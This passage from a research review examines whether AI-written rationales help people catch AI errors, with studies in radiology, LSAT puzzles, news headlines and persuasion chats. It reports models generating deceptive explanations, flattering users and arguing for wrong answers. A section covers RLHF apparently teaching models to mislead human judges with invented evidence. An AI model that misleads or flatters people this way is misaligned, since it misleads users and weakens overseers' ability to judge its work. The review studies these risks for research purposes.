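The researchers expected accuracy to fall as the text became more persuasive, but they found no detectable difference between the four versions (p = 0.44). They also expected people to follow the AI more with each step up in persuasiveness. People followed it significantly more often with the neutral rationale than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03), and the persuasive version showed a similar but weaker pattern. The increase tapered off with the extreme version, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off, and people took much longer to decide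 after reading it. The neutral rationale, which was the plainest and the closest to how doctors write reports, was therefore the most effective at getting people to follow the AI.

Marusich and colleagues then found that people followed the AI's wrong predictions more often when they saw a rationale, and that this increase was at least as large as the increase for correct predictions. About 30% of people in the groups with no rationale or a neutral one were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23% in the two persuasive conditions. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, and the researchers had not planned either comparison in advance, so both results need confirming.

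The task also left little room for a rationale to help. The table of facts couldn't settle whether a student had passed, and the rationale was mostly based on the same facts. Readers therefore couldn't use it to verify the answer, which is Fok and Weld's condition for a useful explanation. These results don't rule out that a rationale could help a radiologist by pointing to a particular spot on a film.

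### Why accuracy hardly moves

In these experiments, adding a rationale generally made people accept more of what the AI proposed, including more of its errors. The main exceptions were the proposals that GPT-4 recommended passing, where the rationale made no difference, and the extremely persuasive text. Overall accuracy or decision quality seldom changed much, because people also accepted more correct answers, which offset the harm from accepting more wrong ones.

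If a rationale raises acceptance of correct answers by $g$ and of wrong answers by $h$, and $e$ is again the AI's error rate, accuracy changes by

$$(1-e)\,g - e\,h$$

In the study by Marusich and colleagues, $e$ was roughly 0.3. If a rationale had raised acceptance of both correct and wrong answers by five percentage points, accuracy would have risen by two points. With 80 people per version and 20 judgements each, chance can shift the difference between two versions by about three points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed such a gain. For accuracy to stay the same, acceptance of wrong answers would have to rise 2.3 times as much as acceptance of correct ones.

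Overall accuracy can therefore stay the same when reviewers correct fewer of the AI's errors but also override fewer of its correct answers. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### When higher acceptance costs more than it gains

Let $c$ be the harm from accepting a wrong answer, measured in needless rejections of correct ones. If $c$ is 10, one missed error is as bad as ten needless rejections. A rationale then does more harm than good when

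$$c > \frac{(1-e)\,g}{e\,h}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 AI answers, with a rationale that raises acceptance of both right and wrong answers by ten points. The last three columns show the rationale's net benefit, measured in needless rejections avoided, after subtracting the harm from the additional wrong answers accepted. A negative number means the rationale does more harm than good.

| AI error rate | Needless rejections avoided | Additional errors accepted | Net benefit, $c$ = 1 | Net benefit, $c$ = 10 | Net benefit, $c$ = 100 |
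|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 0 | −450 | −4,950 |
| 25% | 75 | 25 | 50 | −175 | −2,425 |
| 10% | 90 | 10 | 80 | −10 | −910 |
| 3% | 97 | 3 | 94 | 67 | −203 |
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 98 | 89 | −1 |

In the column for $c$ = 1, both mistakes count equally, as they do in accuracy, and the rationale never looks harmful. With $c$ = 10, it does harm once the AI is wrong more than about 9% of the time. With $c$ = 100, it does harm even at an error rate of 1%, though only just.

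The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues suggests that written explanations would do more harm than good if accepting a bad recommendation did more than about six times as much harm as rejecting a good one. The true threshold could be very different, since the rise in acceptance of bad recommendations may have been due to chance.

When an AI is rarely wrong, showing its rationale is more likely to improve review, but review is less likely to be worthwhile at all. Suppose the AI is wrong 3% of the time, and reviewers who see only its answers accept 80% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, they catch 15 of the 30 errors and needlessly reject 194 correct answers. If a rationale adds ten percentage points to both acceptance rates, they catch 12 errors and needlessly reject 97 correct answers. If a missed error is as bad as fewer than about 8 needless rejections,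 it is best to accept everything without review. Between 8 and 32, review with the rationale is best, and above 32, review with the answer alone is best. An organisation that reviews answers because errors are very serious is likely to be above 32, and so to do better without the rationale.

The two kinds of error also often affect different people. When MIT Solve passes a weak proposal to the next round, a judge loses some time, but wrongly rejecting a good proposal ends its chances in that competition. In radiology, avoiding needless second looks saves the reader time, but a missed finding harms the patient. Judging a rationale only by how much it speeds up the work leaves out the harm from wrong rejections and missed findings.

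People may be more careful when errors have consequences for them, which would change the acceptance rates in this calculation. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, using difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong by design. Participants could always decline to answer. With AI advice available, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3% and accuracy fell from 27% to 9% (Constantin, 2026, *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*). When the researchers rewarded accuracy and penalised errors, people followed the advice less and declined to answer more often, though still far less often than people without AI. These experiments tested advice, not rationales, but they suggest that with higher stakes people would accept fewer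 wrong answers and still be less cautious than people without AI.

An average error rate can also hide cases where a rationale does more harm than good. As a made-up example, suppose an AI's statement that there is no pneumothorax is wrong on 1% of routine chest films, but on 10% of films taken after a lung biopsy, which can cause one. Suppose also that missing a pneumothorax is as bad as 30 needless second looks. A rationale that raises acceptance of right and wrong statements alike by ten percentage points then has a net benefit equal to avoiding 69 second looks per 1,000 routine films, but does net harm equal to 210 second looks per 1,000 films taken after a biopsy. If one film in ten follows a biopsy, the rationale still has a net benefit when averaged over all films.

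## What makes a wrong rationale convincing

Averages over many rationales also hide the fact that some wrong rationales convince far more readers than others. One reason is that the more convincing ones are longer.

### Length and confident wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 online participants to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. Participants saw each question with the model's answer and explanation, and most lacked the knowledge to answer it themselves. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which participants never saw. For a multiple-choice question, this confidence is the probability the model assigned to the option it chose.

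The researchers compared the two using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. The models' internal confidence therefore contained a good deal of information about their errors, most of which was missing from the text.

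In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length and wording of the explanations. For one model, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version had about nine words and gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People believed the answer more when the text was longer, but they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word version). Readers who cannot judge the content may be treating length as a sign of quality.

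Wording also had a strong effect. People believed answers that began "I am sure" more than those that began "I am somewhat sure", and believed those that began "I am not sure" least. The researchers had told the model how sure to sound, and it produced reasons to match. In one case, the model had correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together. When told to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction. Because a model can invent doubts as easily as reasons, hedged wording is useful only if it reflects the model's actual confidence.

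When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match that confidence, people were better at judging the model's answers, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across these experiments, when people rejected the model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time, while the model's was right 39% of the time. Honest wording can reduce misplaced confidence, but to correct an error, readers must also be able to find the right answer.

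These models are several generations old, and the researchers chose questions that the models answered correctly only about 50% to 63% of the time. The underlying problem remains wherever the text leaves out the model's confidence. "No pneumothorax" in a draft report reads the same whether the model gave it a probability of 55% or 99%.

### Reasons for a wrong answer

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested what a false reason adds to a wrong verdict. In the study, 589 people rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict and then revised their ratings. Some participants saw only "This is false" or "This is true", while others also saw a reason. GPT-3 wrote the reasons by completing "This is FALSE because" or "This is TRUE because", so each reason supported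 whichever verdict the researchers had typed.

A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points and lowered belief in true ones by about 1.7. Adding a false reason increased these effects by a further 0.3 and 0.7 points. As in the MIT Solve experiment, the reason added to the harm, but most of it came from the verdict.

Danry and colleagues also report that false reasons changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This doesn't necessarily mean that false reasons are more persuasive. Someone who first rates a true headline 4 out of 5 can move up by only one point after an honest reason, but down by three after a false one. If first ratings leaned towards the truth, false reasons had more room to change them. The researchers also hadn't planned this comparison in advance.

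The honest and false reasons didn't differ detectably in length, reading level, sentiment or subjectivity, so these features didn't help readers spot the false ones. Some reasons would not have supported the verdict even if they had been true, and people believed false headlines less when the reason had this flaw. That fits Kim and colleagues' finding about explanations that contradict themselves. For true headlines, faulty logic made no detectable difference to belief.

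When a false headline came with a false reason, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic believed it slightly more than others did. Participants rated their own knowledge, so the ratings may reflect overconfidence more than knowledge.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), by Jones, Wong and colleagues, reports a larger effect. In one experiment, 420 students answered questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. An AI assistant then disagreed with each student's most confident correct answer. When the assistant only stated its wrong answer, 17% of students switched to it, compared with 42% when the assistant, GPT-4.5, argued for it in a short chat. An ordinary rationale would probably add less than these 25 percentage points, because the researchers had told the model to be as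 persuasive as possible and it could reply to objections.

The arguments also helped students recognize correct answers. The table shows how often students who had disagreed with the assistant switched to its answer in the experiment's earlier rounds, when nobody told them who was right.

| What the assistant gave | Switched when the assistant was right (%) | Switched when the assistant was wrong (%) |
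|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 25 | 32 |
| Arguments in a chat | 81 | 48 |

On questions where the students felt sure of their own answer, arguments increased acceptance of correct answers by 56 points and of wrong answers by 16. Pooling their four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that a true claim was about 17 points more persuasive than a false one when a person was 90% sure of the opposing answer, but only about one point more when the person was 50% sure. An argument may therefore help people who already know something about the question but persuade everyone else about equally well whether it is true or false.

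The researchers also looked for tactics associated with persuading the student. The clearest was flattery in the assistant's first message, which was associated with about 2.5 times the odds of success. Flattery may not be the cause, because they did not assign it at random. GPT-5, which they used in their last experiment, flattered people in 8% of chats on comparable questions, against 40% for GPT-4.5. When arguing for a wrong answer, however, it made misleading statements more often.

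### Whether readers can check the steps

If a rationale helps mainly when people can check it, its effect should depend on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports three relevant experiments, all with university students paid for each correct answer.

In two experiments, students solved RAVEN puzzles, which show a grid of shapes with one panel missing and eight candidates to fill it. In the smaller experiment, 27 students gave an answer, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could revise their own answer each time. When they saw the AI's answer, their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, but their confidence hardly changed (3.66 to 3.61 on a five-point scale). After the explanation, their confidence rose to 3.81, but their accuracy did not improve (48.8%). The explanations were a mixture of written rationales and saliency maps, so these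 figures don't isolate the effect of text.

The other two experiments gave each student ten questions, of which the AI had answered six correctly and four wrongly. One used RAVEN puzzles with 100 students, and the other used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with 80 students. Both divided the students into groups of 20. The percentages in the table are as published, except for the 57.0%, which is calculated from the two figures beside it.

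| Task and what students saw | Correct answers accepted | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEN: answer and rationale | 84.2 | 16.2 | 57.0 |
| RAVEN: answer and probability of each option | 75.8 | 37.5 | 60.5 |
| LSAT: answer only | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| LSAT: answer and expert's explanation | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
| LSAT: answer and probability of each option | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |
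| LSAT: answer and rationale | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |

On RAVEN, students without AI were right 24.6% of the time. The groups with AI scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no detectable differences among them. Error recovery was lowest with the rationale, but the differences between groups were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

On the LSAT questions, adding the rationale to the answer raised students' accuracy by 24 points, a much larger gain than Palod and colleagues or Mishra and colleagues found. Only students who saw the rationale did better than the AI, which scored 60%. They accepted more of its correct answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, but still left over half of its errors uncorrected.

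One possible interpretation is that written rationales help when readers can check the steps on the page. An LSAT question, its options and the rationale are all text, so a reader can compare them directly. To check a rationale for a RAVEN puzzle, a reader has to turn a phrase like "the shapes rotate" into a comparison between panels. This interpretation would fit Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they make checking possible. It would also suggest that radiology drafts are hard to check, because their sentences describe an image.

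But the two tasks differed in other ways. ChatGPT-5 wrote the LSAT rationales, while an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote those for RAVEN. Claude had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles, so the researchers had to give it the numbers. They asked for an explanation of the best answer for RAVEN, but for a sentence or two about every option for the LSAT, so students could read about the right answer even when the AI had chosen another. The LSAT format resembles Palod and colleagues' arguments for and against, and this difference in format may have mattered more than the kind of task.

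The experts' explanations also count against the simplest version of the idea, that being able to check the text on the page is enough to make readers accurate. They too were sentences about a verbal question, yet students who read them were far less accurate than those who read the model's rationales. Being able to check the text may still be necessary.

The recovery figures also have problems. The researchers chose a separate set of RAVEN puzzles for each group, so students with the rationale and students with the probabilities were recovering from different errors. On the LSAT, each group's figure comes from 80 judgements about the same four questions. If those judgements were independent, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 15 points. The rationale's 20-point lead over the answer alone is larger than that, but its 11-point lead over the expert explanations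 isn't. The paper also prints identical test results for LSAT accuracy and LSAT recovery, probably because one set was copied by mistake.

The gain in LSAT accuracy is large enough to take seriously. To find its cause, an experimenter could have one model write rationales for the same questions, some covering only the chosen answer and others covering every option. Using both verbal and visual questions would separate the effect of the task from the effect of the rationale's text.

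### Details the model never saw

A specific detail can make an explanation look as though the model examined the image. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations would reveal that a system could not see colour. They gave visual question-answering systems either a colour picture or a greyscale copy. The 160 participants always saw the colour picture and didn't know about the greyscale copies. Half saw only the systems' answers, and the other half also saw the explanations.

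The researchers used 128 items, half from greyscale input. They selected questions that a system answered correctly in colour but wrongly in greyscale, so that the missing colour was the likely cause of the error. They expected the explanations to reveal this fault, for example by naming the wrong colours.

But the systems often guessed the colours correctly from the question or the scene. One system, asked what season a greyscale copy of a picture showed, answered "fall" "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". In another case, the question mentioned large yellow shiny objects, and the explanation referred to "a large yellow shiny cylinder", although the system had received no colour information. In both cases, a language prior filled in for missing visual information, as it does when a model writes "no pneumothorax" by default about a normal film. An automatic measure of how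 closely the explanations resembled human-written ones gave almost the same scores for colour and greyscale input.

Participants rated the systems from 1 to 5. On the greyscale items, where the researchers had removed the systems' ability to recognize colours, explanations still raised the average rating for that ability from about 1.7 to 2.2. They also raised ratings for shapes, materials and understanding of the scene by roughly half a point, and the rating for overall competence from 1.7 to 2.0.

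These ratings were still low because participants could see from the picture that the answers were wrong. The experiment therefore shows that the explanations hid the cause of the errors, but not that people accepted the errors. A reader without the picture could not check the answers this way, and He and colleagues developed their quality scores with that situation in mind. The systems were also small models trained to imitate human explanations.

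### Training on human approval

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's outputs, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its outputs high scores. If people approve an error because it looks right, the reward model can learn to score similar errors highly.

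The measures of acceptance show why this can favour persuasive errors. With an error rate $e$, people approve this share of a model's answers:

$$\text{approval} = (1-e)A_c + eA_w$$

Training can raise approval by lowering the model's error rate, $e$, or by raising $A_w$, the rate at which people accept wrong answers. If $e$ falls by $\Delta$ and nothing else changes, approval rises by only $(A_c - A_w)\Delta$, where $A_c$ is the rate at which people accept correct answers and $A_c - A_w$ is discrimination. So the worse people are at telling right answers from wrong ones, the less approval rises when the model becomes more accurate.

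When Palod and colleagues' participants saw only the answer, they accepted correct answers about 6 percentage points more often than wrong ones. If they were the judges, reducing the error rate by ten points would raise approval by only 0.6 points. Making wrong answers persuasive enough to be accepted ten points more often would raise approval by five points, because half of the answers were wrong.

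In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then judged the results, with a limit of three minutes for each question and ten minutes for each program. RLHF raised their approval by 6 to 14 points, while correctness hardly improved.

Acceptance of wrong answers rose much more. It went from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the question-answering task, from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general one trained on users' preferences between chatbot replies, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. People spent at least as long checking the new outputs as the old ones, so carelessness does not explain the change.

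Before RLHF, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which revealed its errors. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one example, it supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and a participant cited those statistics as a reason for agreeing. Wrong programs also became harder to read after RLHF, and more of them passed the few simple tests that people wrote to check them.

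A later paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the explanation of how these models came to behave this way. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and encouraged models to exploit the reward. When they corrected and reran one experiment, accuracy rose above 70%, and the model no longer gained reward without improving at the task.

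One of the bugs cut the model's input short. When Chandna and colleagues left that bug in place and fixed the others, accuracy stayed close to chance, which makes sense because a model that doesn't receive the whole passage often can't find the right answer. But the model no longer exploited the reward, so the shortened input alone doesn't explain why the original model did.

The re-examination covered the training in one experiment and used no new human judges. It also switched to a newer base model, which may account for some of the improvement. The human judgements Wen and colleagues collected still show that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, but it is now doubtful whether ordinary RLHF produces such models. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, but the re-examined experiment is no longer good evidence of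 how strong the effect is.

### Learning from an assistant's mistakes

People might learn to discount persuasive text from an assistant that keeps making mistakes. Jones and colleagues tested this in two experiments with about 125 students each. Every student had five chats with GPT-4.5, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. Depending on the student, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong in the first four chats. In the fifth, it disagreed with the student on a question the student had felt unsure about, and it was right about half the time. Students learned the correct answer after each chat in only one of the experiments.

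The table shows the percentage who adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth chat.

| Assistant's record in the first four chats | Students told the correct answers | Students not told |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95 | 90 |
| Right half the time | 80 | 88 |
| Always wrong | 61 | 89 |

Feedback made a large difference, but even students who had just learned that the assistant was wrong four times in a row followed it 61% of the time. That was significantly above the roughly 40% expected from students who would have changed their answer anyway. The researchers based this estimate on the assumption that a completely unsure person would switch half the time and a certain one never. The students followed the assistant this often even though they had rated it as unreliable, at 2.5 out of 7 on average.

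Without feedback, the assistant's record made no difference to how sceptical the students were on the last question. This was so even though, in the first four chats, they had resisted the assistant that was always wrong more often than the one that was always right on questions they felt sure about.

The experiment with 420 students repeated this test, but students were randomly assigned to receive feedback or not. This time, the last chat was about the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. An assistant that had always been wrong persuaded 48% of students without feedback and 21% of those with it. The 21% was not significantly above the expected 3%, but the groups were so small that the comparison could easily have missed a real effect.

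In a fourth experiment, with 386 adults recruited online, people received advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. GPT-5 persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it in the first chat, compared with 50% for human advisers. Its messages were about four times as long, which may have helped, though it also had more knowledge about the questions. Trust in the AI was therefore high before it had any track record, and only evidence of its mistakes lowered that trust.

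Participants earned nothing extra for being right, and the assistant was following instructions to persuade them, so a professional checking an ordinary draft should be harder to mislead. But reviewers of medical drafts rarely find out quickly whether they were right, and in that respect they are closer to the students who never learned the correct answers.

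## What happens when clinicians read AI rationales beside medical images

In the chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 X-rays with an AI's advice. All had passed a short screening quiz on reading chest X-rays, but none was a fully trained radiologist. For each X-ray, the AI named one finding as present, such as pneumonia, and the participant answered "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". The AI was right on 70% of the X-rays.

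Participants read four sets of 20 films. For one set, they saw only the AI's finding. For the other three, they also saw a saliency map, a written rationale, or both. The researchers told participants that a different AI had advised on each set, although one classifier had produced all the advice. They rotated the films across the four conditions and doubled the payment of the best-performing fifth of participants. Nobody read films without AI, so the experiment cannot show whether the advice helped, only how the formats compare.

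Overall accuracy did not differ detectably between the four conditions. When the AI was wrong, however, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with the text alone than with the text and a saliency map, and 6.2 points less accurate than with the map alone. Each condition had about 510 judgements of wrong advice, so chance alone could produce a difference of about six points, and both results are only just outside that range.

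Across all wrong advice, Kayser and colleagues report no significant difference between text explanations and no explanation, so the gap between text and maps could exist partly because maps help people notice errors.

The AI in this experiment only suggested that findings were present, so its wrong advice was always a false alarm. Participants who over-relied on it reported disease that wasn't there, while those who rejected correct advice missed a real finding, which may well be the more harmful mistake. The experiment provides little evidence about how readers respond when an AI wrongly reports no pneumothorax.

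### True statements in support of a wrong diagnosis

Three experienced radiologists had judged whether each suggested finding was present and rated each explanation's correctness from 1 to 7. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median rating, then divided each group by whether the AI was right. The table shows the four resulting categories, with an example of each.

| | Lower-rated explanation | Higher-rated explanation |
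|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | Revealing: the AI wrongly suggests a partly collapsed lung and explains it badly | Misleading: the AI wrongly suggests bleeding in the lungs and explains it well |
| AI right | Confusing: the AI correctly suggests that the patient has inhaled food or fluid, but explains it badly | Convincing: the AI correctly suggests pneumonia and explains it well |

The radiologists judged whether an explanation pointed to features on the film that would be relevant to the diagnosis it supported, so an explanation of a wrong diagnosis can get a high rating. Suppose a film shows a hazy patch at the base of the right lung, caused by a partial collapse. If an AI suggests pneumonia and cites the patch, a reader who checks the film will find the patch there and may accept the wrong diagnosis.

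In the misleading category, people agreed with the AI 10.1 percentage points more often when they saw a text explanation than when they saw none. This is the experiment's best evidence that the text can do harm, because the comparison group judged similar films without it. But the AI's advice was wrong for only 24 of the 80 films, and the misleading category included only some of those.

This result complicates Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when people can check them. The reader has to check both whether the patch exists and whether it would look the same if the diagnosis were different.

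Text also made people more likely to accept correct advice that came with a poor explanation. In this "confusing" category, they were 6.6 points more accurate with text alone than with a map alone, and 5.7 points more accurate than with both. Across all films, they agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text alone and 63.8% on average in the other conditions. Explanation quality affected accuracy less with text alone than when the explanation included a map.

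Clinicians seem to recognize incorrect saliency maps more easily than incorrect written rationales. Kayser and colleagues found that, among participants who rightly rejected the AI's advice, those who saw less correct maps rated them as more useful, perhaps because a map that highlighted an irrelevant part of the chest helped them spot the error. The study found no such pattern for text.

Text and maps worked best together when a correct finding came with a good explanation or a wrong finding came with a poor one. The last column of the table shows accuracy on those films. The figure for text alone is as published, and the others are calculated from the published differences.

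| Shown with the AI's finding | Average preference rank (1 is best) | Seconds per film | Accuracy when explanation quality matched the advice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.98 | 36.0 | 77.3 |
| Saliency map | 3.11 | 39.6 | 79.1 |
| Text | 1.85 | 42.8 | 76.5 |
| Text and saliency map | 2.05 | 43.1 | 83.6 |

Participants liked text best, but it gave the lowest accuracy on these films. They also guessed that the AI with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although both were equally accurate. Adding a map to the text took almost no extra time.

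With this many comparisons, some will look significant by chance, so Kayser and colleagues repeated their tests with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among significant results. Some effects were no longer significant. The only effect they name as still significant is the benefit of combining text and maps when explanation quality matched the advice. The over-reliance results are less secure, because they reported those p-values only as below 0.05, while the original p-values for the combined format's benefit were mostly below 0.005.

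The answer key is also uncertain, because the three radiologists agreed only moderately about which findings were present. Their kappa values were between 0.45 and 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Some of the advice counted as wrong was therefore debatable.

### Radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a seemingly opposite result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case consisted of a patient description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed their diagnoses rather than choosing from a list.

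The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: 24 saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, 30 saw the five most likely diagnoses with a short reason for each, and 23 saw a chain of thought leading to one diagnosis. The chains of thought averaged 189 words and the lists 209.

The table shows how each format affected accuracy and how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model. The two figures in a range are for advice with correct and incorrect explanations. For the list, "right" and "wrong" refer to its first diagnosis.

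| Format | Cases the model got right (of 20) | Accuracy gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) | Followed when right (%) | Followed when wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 15 | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90 | 25–31 |
| List of five diagnoses | 13 | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88 | 63–80 |
| Chain of thought | 16 | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94 | 30 |

Radiologists who saw the chain of thought were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list (3.2 to 16.3). The advantage over a single diagnosis was no longer significant at the 5% level once the researchers adjusted for differences in experience and skills between the groups (P = 0.08).

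Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this for the chain of thought over the list, but not over a single diagnosis. Radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time with the chain of thought and 25% to 31% of the time with a single diagnosis.

The published percentages and group sizes are enough to calculate where the 7.2-point gain came from. Radiologists shown the chain of thought gave the model's correct diagnosis in 340 of 460 assessments (73.9%), compared with 320 of 480 (66.7%) for those shown a single diagnosis. This difference accounts for the whole gain. About 4.4 points came from the model being right on one more case when it wrote out its reasoning, and about 2.8 came from radiologists accepting more of its correct answers. Radiologists' corrections of the model's errors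 added about the same amount to accuracy in both groups.

Radiologists in the chain-of-thought group also corrected fewer than a third of the model's errors. The model alone was right on 80% of cases and more accurate than any group of radiologists, so this group must have scored below 80%. Accepting correct diagnoses accounted for 73.9 points of that score, so correcting errors can have added only about six points of a possible 20. The radiologists rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses but usually replaced them with another wrong one.

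When the AI's diagnosis was correct, the radiologists followed it 94.0% of the time if its chain of thought was flawed and 90.8% of the time if its chain of thought was correct. If they had been using the reasoning to check the diagnosis, errors in the reasoning should have made them more hesitant.

Some evidence suggests that the reasoning helped beyond improving the model's accuracy. After adjustment for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with the chain of thought as with a single diagnosis. But when the researchers looked only at cases where the diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in all three formats, the chain of thought had no significant effect. Accuracy on those cases was 94.0% with the chain of thought, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with a single diagnosis and 77.6% without AI. Spitzer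 and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where AI support made more difference. It also appears to cover only eight cases, so it could easily miss a real effect.

The list did the most harm when its first diagnosis was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five possibilities makes the list feel complete, so people stop looking for others. This doesn't explain why so many radiologists chose the first diagnosis, because in three of the seven cases where it was wrong, the correct one was second on the list. The radiologists may have read the ranking as an order of likelihood, although the model had not calculated any probabilities. The formats also failed on different cases, which may account for some of the gap.

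Like the list of diagnoses, Palod and colleagues' arguments for and against an answer presented more than one possibility, but there was no sign that they increased acceptance of wrong answers. The list gave a reason for each diagnosis but no systematic case against any of them. Seeing alternatives may be less useful than seeing the case against the model's preferred answer.

### Better rationales for right and wrong suggestions

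Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital examined the quality of rationales in a study published in *Radiology* on August 11, 2026. *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that 10 readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-rays, CT, MRI or PET scans. According to *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, an account of the study by the company RT Medical, the readers first worked without AI. In a second session, they received suggestions and rationales from one of two models, assigned at random, and chose from multiple-choice answers.

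Better rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) and more likely to accept incorrect ones (odds ratio 1.71). The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the factor by which those odds change.

Suppose, for example, that readers accept 80% of correct suggestions and 30% of wrong ones. Applying each odds ratio once would raise acceptance to about 84% for correct suggestions and 42% for wrong ones. The gap between the two rates would shrink from 50 points to about 41. Accuracy would rise if the AI were wrong less than about 22% of the time and fall if it were wrong more often.

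One patient in the study had a solitary fibrous tumour in her chest wall. The model suggested synovial sarcoma, a type of cancer, with a rationale that scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted that diagnosis. In another case, the model correctly suggested mucormycosis, a fungal infection, with a rationale that scored 5. Three of five readers had initially chosen another diagnosis, but all five gave the right one after seeing the model's output.

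In these examples, it is also hard to separate the effect of the rationale from the effect of the suggestion. Synovial sarcoma may have been a reasonable guess from the images, and readers might have accepted it without any text. It is also easier to write a good rationale for a reasonable guess than for an absurd one. Song and colleagues did not randomly assign good and bad rationales to the same suggestion, so their odds ratios may partly reflect how plausible the suggestions were. Kayser and colleagues' comparison with similar films without an explanation handles this problem better, though it includes few films.

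Higher-quality rationales were associated with more acceptance of wrong suggestions, but readers with more expertise were less likely to accept them (odds ratio 0.54), as were readers more confident in their own answers (0.80). In the invented example, applying the odds ratio for expertise would bring acceptance of wrong suggestions back down from 42% to about 28%.

Readers were also more likely to handle the model's suggestions appropriately when the model was more confident (odds ratio 3.82), though this association was weaker among experts. This fits Steyvers and colleagues' finding that a model's confidence contains information about its errors.

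### A wrong category without any text

Even without a rationale, an AI suggestion can mislead clinicians. In a 2023 mammography experiment, Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard code for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Both experienced and inexperienced readers were susceptible to incorrect suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects physicians' diagnoses, appraises this kind of evidence and reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when AI suggestions were incorrect.

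These radiologists had no persuasive paragraph to read, so fluent writing cannot explain their errors. In Danry and colleagues' experiment with news headlines, most of the harm also came from the AI's verdict alone. Removing the rationale from a medical AI would therefore leave much of the over-reliance in place.

Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments as a reason for further research, not as proof of how large the effect is in clinical practice. Radiologists at work have a patient to protect, but they also have less time per image than readers in these experiments.

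Knowing about AI's weaknesses doesn't seem to be enough protection either. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Doctors can learn from general training that language models make mistakes, but not whether a particular diagnosis is wrong.

### What could explain the different results

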